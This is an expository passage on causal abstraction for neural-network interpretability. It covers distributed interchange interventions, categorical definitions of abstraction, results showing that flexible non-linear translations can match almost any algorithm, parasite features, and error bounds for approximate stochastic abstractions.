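the left side contains only zeros and ones if L is deterministic. Because τ is surjective, every row of H appears on the right side, so H must be deterministic too. A stochastic high-level model can be an exact abstraction only if the low-level model includes some randomness, either in its inputs or in its outputs.

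The first source of randomness is the distribution of the inputs. Take a network with hidden units u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₃, and output y = u + v. Suppose x₃ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the other inputs, and the high-level model leaves it out. That model has a variable S for x₁ + x₂ and a variable Y for the output. Given S, Y equals S or S + 1, each with probability one half, so the high-level mechanism for Y is stochastic even though the network's own mechanisms are deterministic.

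Correlated inputs cause more trouble because they can confound the high-level variables, even if the network processes the inputs separately. Suppose x₂ is always 0, and x₁ and x₃ both copy the same fair coin. Without intervention, S = 1 always occurs with Y = 2. But if someone sets S to 1, Y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. No mechanism from S to Y gives both the observational and the interventional results, because the coin is a hidden common cause of S and Y.

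Sampling is the second source. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Every mechanism is a function if the causal model outputs the list of probabilities. If it outputs the token instead, the last box is stochastic, and its noise variable is the random number the program uses. To generate longer text, the program adds each token to the next input, so the full diagram repeats the network's boxes once per token, with a new noise variable each time.

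### A concept spread over two neurons

A second network computes the same output from the same inputs, but with different hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃

y = h₁

The high-level hypothesis is that the network first adds x₁ and x₂ and then adds x₃:

S = x₁ + x₂

Y = S + x₃

An interchange intervention can test this. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). If S takes its value from the source, it becomes 9. x₃ keeps its base value of 3, so the high-level model predicts 12. The table shows what happens in the network when different quantities take their values from the source. As before, u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₃, and we can calculate them from the two neurons as u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/2.

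| Taken from the source | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| h₁ | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| h₂ | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| u | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| v | 9 | −3 | 9 |

Only swapping u gives 12. Swapping v also gives the correct output, since the high-level model predicts 3 + 6 = 9 if only x₃ comes from the source.

No cluster of hidden neurons makes the high-level model a constructive abstraction of this network, or even an interchange abstraction. Neither neuron alone determines S. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2) both give h₁ = 6, and (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 2) both give h₂ = 0, but S differs within each pair. The two neurons together determine S, but replacing both also replaces x₃. Neurons like these, which help represent more than one concept, are called polysemantic.

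The successful swap depends on h₂, even though h₂ has no effect on the output. The swap changes h₁ to 9 + (h₁ − h₂)/2, where h₁ and h₂ in the formula are the base values. Deleting h₂ wouldn't change the network's output for any input, but we couldn't calculate S from h₁ alone. The hypothesis that the network adds x₃ to S therefore holds only if we include a neuron that the network doesn't use.

### Changing coordinates before abstracting

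Lorenz and Tull handle such cases in two steps. They first use an invertible map ρ to rewrite the network in new variables, then relate the rewritten network to the high-level model by an ordinary abstraction. They call the combination an iso-constructive abstraction if the second step is a constructive abstraction, and an iso-interchange abstraction if that step is an interchange abstraction.

To rewrite the network, they combine all its mechanisms into one function F. It takes a value for every variable, leaves the inputs unchanged, and recalculates all the other variables at once from the values it received. In the example,

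F(x, h₁, h₂, y) = (x, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₂ − x₃, h₁)

where x stands for all three inputs. A set of values is a possible run of the network exactly when F leaves it unchanged. For the input (1, 2, 3), the only such set has h₁ = 6, h₂ = 0 and y = 6.

The map ρ replaces h₁ and h₂ with u and v, and leaves the inputs and y alone. In the new variables, the function becomes

(ρ ∘ F ∘ ρ⁻¹)(x, u, v, y) = (x, x₁ + x₂, x₃, u + v)

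Each entry shows what the corresponding variable depends on. The new graph has arrows from x₁ and x₂ to u, from x₃ to v, and from u and v to y, so this is the network from the previous example. In the second step, S corresponds to u, Y corresponds to y, and the high-level model leaves out v. The abstraction is even mechanism-level, because the mechanism for S corresponds to the box for u, and the mechanism for Y corresponds to the boxes for v and y.

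Not every invertible map is suitable. It must transform the inputs separately from the other variables, and the new graph must not contain a cycle, either before or after any of the interventions under consideration. Suppose a network has the form x → a → b and each variable copies the one before it. If we replace a and b with p = a + b and q = a − b, the mechanism for p becomes

p = x + (p + q)/2

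Now p depends on itself, so the definition excludes this map. The definition always allows a change of coordinates within one layer, because the units in a layer do not affect each other.

Setting u to 9 in the rewritten network corresponds to a distributed intervention on the original one. Lorenz and Tull show that it replaces F with

ρ⁻¹ ∘ break ∘ ρ ∘ F

One calculates the neurons' values as usual, converts them to the new variables, overwrites u with 9 (the step called "break"), and converts back. In the example, the mechanisms for the two neurons become h₁ = 9 + x₃ and h₂ = 9 − x₃. This is not a do-intervention on the neurons, because both still depend on x₃. A distributed interchange intervention has the same form, but the new value of u comes from running the network on the source input and converting the result.

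Geiger and colleagues had already developed a non-categorical theory of such cases. They argue that ordinary interventions can't isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of neurons, since they replace each neuron's mechanism entirely. Their remedy is the interventional, a rule that takes the old mechanisms and returns new ones. To set u to 9, for example, the rule is

new h₁ = 9 + (old h₁ − old h₂)/2

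new h₂ = 9 − (old h₁ − old h₂)/2

One can apply this rule without knowing that the difference between the neurons encodes x₃. Lorenz and Tull's formula is also a rule of this kind, because it builds the new mechanisms from F. Some classes of interventionals behave like ordinary do-interventions in a translated set of variables, and Geiger and colleagues call these classes intervention algebras. For example, setting u and then v has the same effect as setting v and then u.

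According to Lorenz and Tull, earlier work used distributed interchange interventions without deriving their form or defining the corresponding notion of abstraction. Their own definition supplies both. It also guarantees that the combined abstraction covers every high-level do-intervention, and that not intervening on the network corresponds to not intervening on the high-level model. They don't know whether any abstractions other than iso-constructive ones have these two properties.

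The two theories treat cycles differently. Geiger and colleagues allow them because abstracting an acyclic model can produce a cyclic one. For example, their model of the bubble sort algorithm has a cyclic abstraction in which every sorted list is a solution. Lorenz and Tull call this notion of a cyclic model the weakest possible, because it allows any function on the variables, including functions with several solutions or none.

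Distributed abstraction is also harder to express in string diagrams than constructive abstraction. The network's diagram has no wire for u, so one cannot open u by deleting a box. Lorenz and Tull therefore define the combined abstraction as an upward one. For finite sets, they also give a purely diagrammatic version, which bends the outputs of F back to its inputs. The loop gives valid probabilities because an acyclic network has exactly one consistent set of values for each input.

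### Strict, strong and lax functors

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* keeps the concepts as the variables of the causal model and changes the kind of functor. So far, the values of a pair of variables have been all the pairs of their separate values:

F(A ⊗ B) = F(A) × F(B)

A functor with this property is strict. A strong functor requires only an invertible map from the right side to the left. A lax functor requires a map in the same direction, but it need not be invertible.

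In the two-neuron network, let A and B be the concepts u and v. Each has a single number as its value, and the value of the pair is the state of the two neurons. The map

(u, v) ↦ (u + v, u − v)

encodes the concepts in the neurons. It is invertible, so the functor is strong. It is also Lorenz and Tull's ρ⁻¹ restricted to the hidden layer, so the two proposals agree in this example. Formally, the functors in Lorenz and Tull are already strong, but their diagrams leave out the invertible maps, and they don't use them to represent concepts.

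The examples in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* do not refute Beckers and Halpern's conjecture as originally stated. The conjecture concerns only do-interventions at both levels, and setting u while leaving v free is not a do-intervention on the neurons. The paper presents the examples as abstractions that cover every high-level do-intervention without being constructive, which would otherwise count against the conjecture.

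### More concepts than dimensions

The proposals differ more clearly on superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles. For example, two neurons might represent three concepts, a, b and c, as follows:

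h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a − b

If a and b are both 1 and c is 0, the neurons have the values 2 and 0. They have the same values if a and b are both 0 and c is 2. A high-level model whose output is c predicts 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the later layers of the network receive the same activations in both cases, so they can't produce both outputs. The high-level model is therefore not an exact abstraction of the network under any definition that requires the two to agree in both cases.

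A linear change of coordinates doesn't help, because an invertible linear map cannot turn two dimensions into three. The coordinates from the previous example now mix the concepts:

(h₁ + h₂)/2 = a + c/2

(h₁ − h₂)/2 = b + c/2

Even if we only want to study a and b, swapping either coordinate also transfers half of c.

Lorenz and Tull's definition does not require ρ to be linear, so having fewer neurons than concepts does not by itself rule out a suitable map. Two neurons that each take eight values have 64 joint states, the same number as three concepts that each take four values. But an invertible map needs a separate state for every combination of concept values, and in superposition different combinations share a state.

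Lax functors seem better suited to this case, since they don't require an invertible map. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* gives an example with three concepts in a two-dimensional space, where the map that encodes the concepts is not invertible. But the syntax category also contains a diagram that keeps A and discards B and C. If discarding keeps its ordinary meaning, the usual laws for lax functors require that encoding the three values and then applying this diagram returns the value of A. No function can do this in the example, because two combinations with different values of A give the same activations. The proposal therefore needs weaker laws, which the paper does not state.

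### Sparse autoencoders

In practice, superposition can work because only a few concepts are active at once. Suppose a, b and c are never negative, and a and b are never both active. Then the neurons determine all three:

a = max(h₂, 0)

b = max(−h₂, 0)

c = h₁ − |h₂|

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find such a description. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the activations. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* describes the goal of a sparse autoencoder as a natural transformation from the original network, which is a lax model, to a strict model with a separate variable for each concept.

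This describes what a perfect sparse autoencoder would achieve, but the paper gives no algorithm for finding one and no measure of how far a real one falls short. Standard training rewards sparse lists and accurate reconstruction, neither of which ensures that the high-level model predicts the effect of changing one number in the list.

Interventions can also break the sparsity that makes the concepts readable, because they can combine values from two sparse runs into a state that isn't sparse. Suppose that in the base run b is 1 and the other concepts are 0, and in the source run a is 1 and the others are 0. If a takes its value from the source, a and b are both 1 in the high-level model. Encoding this combination gives activations of 2 and 0, and the formulas above then give c = 2.

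One can avoid this by treating a and b as different values of a single variable, d = a − b, which is positive when a is active and negative when b is active. The two neurons now encode two variables, d and c, and the map from neurons to variables is invertible, so Lorenz and Tull's method applies. But one can then no longer activate a and b together in the high-level model. This is reasonable if the concepts exclude each other, as two possible languages of a text do, but not if they just rarely occur together.

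### Circuits as intermediate models

A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a particular task on its own. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* describes circuits using the category whose objects are causal models and whose morphisms are abstractions. A network F implements an algorithm A if there is a morphism from F to A. The slice category over A consists of the models with a morphism to A, together with those morphisms. The coslice category under F consists of the models with a morphism from F, together with those morphisms, and the paper identifies these models with the subnetworks of F.

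A task can itself be a causal model with just two variables, the input and the output. Looking for a circuit then means looking for a model F′ between the network and the task:

F → F′ → A

In the two-neuron network, F′ could be the network without h₂. The output does not depend on h₂, so deleting it is a valid abstraction, and the smaller network still computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

Identifying the objects of the coslice category with subnetworks is too broad, because the category also contains models that merge several neurons or several values. The category also leaves out many circuits in the usual sense. Researchers often isolate a circuit by ablation, setting the rest of the network to zero or to an average value, but deleting a variable in the categorical sense preserves its influence. In the network with hidden units u and v, setting v to zero changes the output from x₁ + x₂ + x₃ to x₁ +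 x₂, whereas deleting v as a variable leaves the output unchanged. Geiger and colleagues instead analyse ablation using a high-level model in which two variables affect a third.

The slice category also doesn't determine which circuit is the best explanation. The whole network always qualifies, since F′ can be F itself, and so does the two-variable model of the task, which has no internal steps. For the two-neuron network, the smaller network without h₂ and the model that calculates S first are both possible intermediate models, if we allow a change of coordinates. We can't refine the first into the second, because S can't be recovered without h₂.

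## How much freedom the translation between levels may have

Lorenz and Tull allow a change of coordinates ρ before an abstraction, and ρ doesn't have to be linear or even continuous. A contrived choice of ρ might therefore match a network to an algorithm that the network doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a match exists for almost any network and any algorithm for the same task.

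Neither Lorenz and Tull nor *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* reports experiments on trained networks. The evidence on how much the translation's freedom matters in practice comes from outside category theory, where researchers usually find the translation by training it.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search, in 2023. A researcher chooses a high-level variable, a layer of the network and a number k. The method then looks for k perpendicular directions in the layer's activations that carry the variable. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, and replaces the base activations h_base with

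h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

where the rows of R are the k directions. The rest of the network runs as usual. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's own weights, until the outputs come as close as possible to what the high-level model predicts for the same swap.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In the previous section's two-neuron network, the single direction (1, 1)/√2 would score 100 per cent, because swapping along it replaces x₁ + x₂ and leaves x₃ unchanged.

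Researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a way to diagnose and improve abstractions of language models. But the method's training compares only outputs, so a good score shows only that some swap produces the right answers, and the network may not normally use the swapped quantity.

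### A translation that fits any algorithm

Suppose a network has two binary inputs and two hidden neurons that copy them, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. It outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. A more roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes a variable P that the network never computes. P is 1 if the inputs differ, and the algorithm outputs 1 if P is 1 or both inputs are 1.

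Now number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4. Choose new coordinates a and b for the hidden layer that both equal this number in every normal run, and let a stand for P. Swapping a produces pairs such as a = 3 and b = 1, which never occur in a normal run, so we can assign them to any unused hidden states. The algorithm requires these outputs:

| | b = 1 (base 00) | b = 2 (base 01) | b = 3 (base 10) | b = 4 (base 11) |
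|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (source 00) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 2 (source 01) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 3 (source 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 4 (source 11) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four normal runs are on the diagonal and already have the right outputs. Of the other 12 pairs, five should give 0 and seven should give 1. We can assign the five to the hidden states (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on, and the seven to (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on. Every interchange intervention then agrees with the algorithm, because the translation contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

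No linear translation can do this. If the base is 00, a linear swap with source 11 changes h₁ + h₂ by the sum of the changes for sources 01 and 10. Each of those changes must exceed 0.5, so their sum exceeds 1. But the algorithm requires an output of 0 for source 11, which allows a change of at most 0.5.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues generalises the lookup table under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
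2. Different inputs never lead to the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has a hidden state that leads to it, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then agrees with the network on all interchange interventions, after a suitable change of coordinates within each layer. In the proof, each new coordinate assigns a different number to every hidden state that arises. Swapping coordinate values produces only countably many new combinations, but uncountably many hidden states lead to each output, so there are always enough unused states for these combinations.

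The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely satisfy the second. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### Whether the categorical conditions exclude it

The comparison in this table is inferred from Lorenz and Tull's definitions and the proof by Sutter and colleagues, and is not a result in either paper.

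| Condition | Does the contrived translation meet it? |
|---|---|
| ρ is deterministic and invertible | Yes |
| ρ transforms the inputs separately | Yes, it leaves them unchanged |
| The rewritten network has no cycles | Yes, it changes coordinates only within layers |
| The models agree on interchange interventions | Yes, by the theorem |
| The models agree on every do-intervention | It can, at least with one intermediate variable |
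| Each high-level mechanism matches a low-level diagram | It can, at least with one hidden layer |

Restricting the models to finite sets doesn't help much. The network then needs enough unused hidden states, but even 16 neurons with 32 bits each have 2⁵¹² states.

The theorem covers only values that arise from other inputs, so by itself it makes iso-interchange abstraction trivial but not iso-constructive abstraction, which requires agreement for every value of the new coordinates. But the counting argument extends to that case if the algorithm has one intermediate variable and the network is continuous. For each input, an intervention can now set *a* to any real number, and each combination of input and value needs its own hidden state with the right output. Every output has as many hidden states as there are real numbers, which is enough for countably many inputs.

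Mechanism-level matching doesn't exclude the example with P. In the rewritten network, both inputs affect a and b, which together determine the output. The mechanism for P corresponds to the box for a, and the mechanism for the output corresponds to the boxes for b and the output. No box belongs to two mechanisms, so the abstraction is extra-simple.

The requirement is stricter when a variable should depend on only some of the inputs. If S is x₁ + x₂, its coordinate must not depend on x₃, so it can't be a number that identifies the whole input. With one hidden layer of at least three neurons, the translation can still avoid this restriction by using one coordinate for S, one for x₃, and a third that identifies the input but doesn't affect the output. In a deeper network, the earlier layers also mix the inputs, and the translation would have to separate them there too. Mechanism-level matching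 therefore restricts the translation more than acyclicity does, but it doesn't solve the problem.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses constructive abstractions because they specify where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. But if the translation ρ is unrestricted, that location may be a coordinate invented to make the test succeed.

### Flexible translations in practice

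The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of translation: selections of whole neurons, orthogonal maps as in distributed alignment search, and reversible neural networks, which are invertible by design and can be highly non-linear.

The most informative test uses small networks trained to follow a known algorithm. Let A, B and C each record whether two input vectors are equal. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps. For a network trained to follow the first formula, orthogonal maps in the second layer scored about 100 per cent for that formula and about 75 per cent for the other. For a network trained to follow the second, they scored about 100 per cent for the second and about 65 per cent for the first.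 When reversible networks replaced the orthogonal maps, the scores were nearly 100 per cent for both formulas in both cases, so they no longer showed which algorithm the trained network had learned.

Flexible translations also succeed on untrained networks. In another task, a small network is given two pairs of vectors and has to decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Reversible networks used as translations scored over 80 per cent on this task even when the small network had random weights.

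Another experiment used four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, an intermediate variable records which person is the giver. Reversible networks scored 100 per cent for untrained models of all four sizes, although only the two larger models learned the task when trained. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. For the largest model, orthogonal maps came close to 100 per cent only after full training.

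Training doesn't always find a translation. In the task with pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm starts by copying the first vector. All three kinds of translation scored about 50 per cent for this algorithm, no better than chance. A reversible network fit 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but not the full set of 1.28 million, which suggests that it was too small to store the necessary table.

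### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table works only for the inputs it contains, so one reply is to test the translation on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment with the untrained 410-million-parameter model using reversible networks. For the trained model, reversible networks still scored 100 per cent, and orthogonal maps scored fairly high.

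This test distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, but it may not distinguish between two algorithms. Both formulas with A, B and C passed, even though their scores also came from inputs that the translations had not seen in training. A network that solves a task well may organise its activations regularly enough for a flexible translation to compute several algorithms' intermediate steps, including ones that the network doesn't use.

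### Restricting the translation to linear maps

Linear translations can't contain arbitrary lookup tables, and in these experiments they came closer to tracking what the network had learned. But the restriction relies on the assumption that networks encode concepts linearly. A linear search can miss a variable that the network uses but encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite recurrent networks that store sequences this way. A method that relies on the assumption also can't easily test it. The same problem arose with probes, classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's activations, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe may be.

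Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with an extra neuron g that records the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing. For simplicity, let g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and let another neuron n make the next verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now use g and m = n − g as coordinates, and swap g while keeping m. If the base is "the man" and the source is "the woman", n becomes

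−1 + 1 − (−1) = 1

and the verb becomes plural. The swap gives the impression that gender controls the number of the verb, when in fact the translation has connected two unrelated neurons.

The paper calls this a parasite feature and proves that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact enough relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter assumptions.

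The experiments used an orthogonal map followed by an invertible linear map on only two coordinates to find parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1b, this was enough for the subject's gender to change the verb's number. Orthogonal maps alone had a weaker effect.

The other main experiment is more worrying because it tests a plausible hypothesis. When Llama-3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a 1. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Orthogonal maps had failed to find this variable in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to succeed. However, in their two-dimensional subspace, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to a direction that changed the answer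 by 10. For the grammatical number of the subject, a feature that the model does use, the two corresponding directions were not perpendicular.

Deleting the whole subspace also had little effect. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12 per cent on average. An algorithm that always set the carry to 0 would get 45 per cent of sums wrong if all final digits were equally common. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama doesn't use the subspace to carry.

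### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A closely related dispute began in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions". According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, an illusion involves two perpendicular directions. Activity along the first differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, while activity along the second can affect the output but doesn't differ between inputs. Swapping activity along a direction between them uses the first to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues consider this unfaithful to the network because it relies on activity that has no effect on the later layers.

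Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation in an earlier layer need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so a swap may involve ignored activity without being misleading. They also argued that the illusions may result from particular evaluation methods, and that whether a result counts as an illusion depends on how causality is defined. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

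In the two-neuron network from the previous section, swapping x₁ + x₂ requires the neuron h₂, which has no effect on the output. This is a reason to doubt the abstraction under Makelov and colleagues' criterion, but Wu and colleagues' argument implies that it is not enough to reject it, because h₁ and h₂ together encode x₁ + x₂.

*Parasite Features* proposes a different criterion, under which a swap is unfaithful if it connects two directions that are causally unrelated in the network, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. This also covers Makelov and colleagues' cases, but the paper defines "causally unrelated" only informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but carrying a 1 and adding 10 are related in arithmetic, so the conclusion about Llama depends on the perpendicular directions and the deletion test.

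### Asking more questions

The deletion test is an example of the third reply, enlarging the set of queries. More queries help only if the translation is fixed before they are added, because a flexible translation can otherwise be fitted to the new queries too, and the theorem already covers every interchange intervention at once. For example, a researcher could train a translation by swapping one variable at a time and then test it by swapping two together.

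*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) changes the training target. Distributed alignment search needs the correct answer after the swap for every pair of prompts. In the new method, the researcher specifies which answers a variable can produce and which of them a swap should yield, and the expected answers come from the network itself. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, this performs about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On natural science questions, it tracks the network's own answers better than a subspace trained on the correct ones. But the training still rewards only outputs, so it doesn't by itself rule out parasite features.

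### Different algorithms for different inputs

An intermediate score is hard to interpret even with a linear translation. If 70 per cent of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right, or right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) keeps the translations linear but lets the high-level model use different algorithms for different inputs.

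In one experiment, the language model GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and each of its 12 layers was searched for subspaces of 256 dimensions. The three numbers could each be swapped separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total could be swapped. In between, no hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum was fully accurate, though the sum of the first two numbers did better than the other partial sums. The hypothesis that the layer contains the total scored 100 per cent at every layer, but it leaves out all the intermediate steps, so a perfect score can be uninformative even with linear maps.

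The combined model assigns each input either to an informative hypothesis, which has intermediate steps, or to this trivial one. A greedy algorithm assigns as many inputs as possible to informative hypotheses while keeping accuracy above a chosen threshold. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs assigned to informative hypotheses.

A second task has 64 logical expressions as inputs. In one comparison, no single hypothesis covered more than half of them with perfect accuracy, while a combination of hypotheses covered 75 per cent. Another combination covered 88 per cent, although each hypothesis in it covered less than half.

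This introduces a new kind of freedom, because the algorithm sorts the inputs using the results of the same swaps used to measure accuracy. A rule that predicts which inputs belong to which hypothesis would be stronger evidence. The advantage of combining models also depends on how much error one accepts. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the single hypotheses for the logical task already cover every input.

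## Stochastic models that match only approximately

The categorical definitions of abstraction all require two channels to be equal. Estimated probability tables rarely satisfy this requirement, even when the true probabilities do. Suppose the true probability that Z = 1 is 0.7 for both Y = 1 and Y = 2, and a researcher estimates each probability from 1,000 trials. The two estimates will usually differ by one or two percentage points, so the square for Z won't commute in the estimated model. An approximate definition needs a way to measure the mismatch and a rule for how it changes when mechanisms are combined.

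### A mismatch that no coarse table can remove

Suppose the chain X → Y → Z keeps its original table for Y, but Z equals 1 with probability 0.1, 0.7 or 0.9 when Y is 0, 1 or 2. If we merge Y's values 1 and 2 into "high", neither the exact condition nor its reversed form holds. The coarse table has only one probability q that Z = 1 when Y is high, but the correct probability is 0.7 under do(Y = 1) and 0.9 under do(Y = 2).

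The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. For a binary variable, this is the absolute difference between the probabilities of a 1. The distance between two channels is the largest total variation distance between their output distributions over all inputs. The errors under the two interventions are therefore |0.7 − q| and |0.9 − q|, and the larger error is minimized at q = 0.8, where both are 0.1.

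| Intervention | Z = 1 in the fine model | Z = 1 in the coarse model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(Y = 1) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| do(Y = 2) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| do(X = 0) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| do(X = 1) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| None, with X a fair coin | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

The errors for Y = 1 and Y = 2 have opposite signs, so they at least partly cancel when the chain produces a mixture of the two values. Without intervention, they cancel completely. A coarse model can therefore predict exactly how often Z is 1 without intervention and still be wrong by 0.1 when someone sets Y.

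### Why errors at most add

Let f and g be the fine mechanisms for Y and Z, and let f′ and g′ be the coarse ones. Suppose the square for Y has error a and the square for Z has error b. To compare the whole fine chain with the whole coarse one, we can go through an intermediate route:

τ_Z ∘ g ∘ f, then g′ ∘ τ_Y ∘ f, then g′ ∘ f′ ∘ τ_X

Moving from the fine chain to the intermediate route changes what happens after f produces a mixture of values of Y. The error for a mixture can't exceed the error for the worst value in it, so this change adds at most b to the error. Moving from the intermediate route to the coarse chain changes the distribution that enters g′. Passing two distributions through the same channel never increases the distance between them, so this change adds at most a. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most a + b.

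In the example, a is 0 and b is 0.1, so the bound for interventions on X is 0.1, five times the actual error. Other models come closer to their bounds. Suppose a 0 passes through two relays that each turn a 0 into a 1 with probability 0.1. A model that treats both relays as perfect has an error of 0.1 for each relay and 0.19 for the pair.

Perrone (2022), in *Markov Categories and Entropy*, makes this kind of bound part of a definition. A divergence on a Markov category gives a non-negative number D(f ‖ f′) for any two channels with the same inputs and outputs. The number is 0 if the channels are equal, and it must satisfy two inequalities:

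D(g ∘ f ‖ g′ ∘ f′) ≤ D(f ‖ f′) + D(g ‖ g′)

D(f ⊗ h ‖ f′ ⊗ h′) ≤ D(f ‖ f′) + D(h ‖ h′)

Copy and discard maps are the same in both models, so they add no divergence. The divergence between two string diagrams of the same shape is therefore at most the sum of the divergences between their corresponding boxes.

In *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra*, Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues (2024) go further by giving rules for deriving distances from diagrams, and they prove that these rules yield exactly the total variation distance between stochastic matrices. But side-by-side wires in their diagrams represent alternative values, not separate variables, so the rules don't apply directly to causal diagrams.

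### Other distances

The two inequalities hold for total variation, and Perrone proves that they also hold for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all values x, and for a related family called the Rényi divergences. They generally fail for the Tsallis divergences, another family. In one example, the divergence of the composite is 1.250, which exceeds the sum of the divergences of the parts, about 1.175.

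The choice matters most for rare events. If an event has probability 0.001 in the fine model and 0 in the coarse one, the mismatch adds only 0.001 to the total variation distance but makes the KL divergence of the fine distribution from the coarse one infinite. The choice makes little difference in the chain, where minimising the worst-case KL divergence gives q = 0.81 instead of 0.8.

### Averages instead of worst cases

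In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Their main example is a climate model that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to two variables. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, but the model's predictions don't match the detailed maps exactly.

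In their framework, the modeller chooses a distance between high-level states, such as the difference between two temperatures. For probabilistic models, the error of an intervention is the expected distance between the translated low-level outcome and the high-level prediction. The error of the abstraction is the largest such error over the permitted interventions, using the translation of the noise that makes this maximum smallest.

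Worst-case error can be too strict a measure, because some low-level interventions are far-fetched. One could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also allow a probability distribution over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, and take the expected error under that distribution.

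Averaging the errors is different from averaging the predictions. Suppose that people who set Y to high choose Y = 1 three quarters of the time and Y = 2 otherwise. The best coarse entry then depends on what we measure:

| Measure | Best q | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two errors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two errors | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Error of the average prediction | 0.75 | 0 |

The last row is the reversed condition again, with an entry that is right for the mixture but for neither intervention in it.

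The expected distance is also stricter than a comparison of distributions, because it compares the models case by case. Let U be a fair coin, and let Z equal U when Y is 1 and 1 − U when Y is 2. Z is a fair coin whether we set Y to 1 or to 2, so a coarse model in which Z copies a fair coin when Y is high gives the right distributions. But however we match the two coins, the coarse Z is wrong every time under one of the two interventions. If the distance between Z = 0 and Z = 1 is 1, the error is 1. This contradicts the paper's proposition that the error is zero if and only if the distributions agree exactly.

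### Errors of mechanisms and errors of queries

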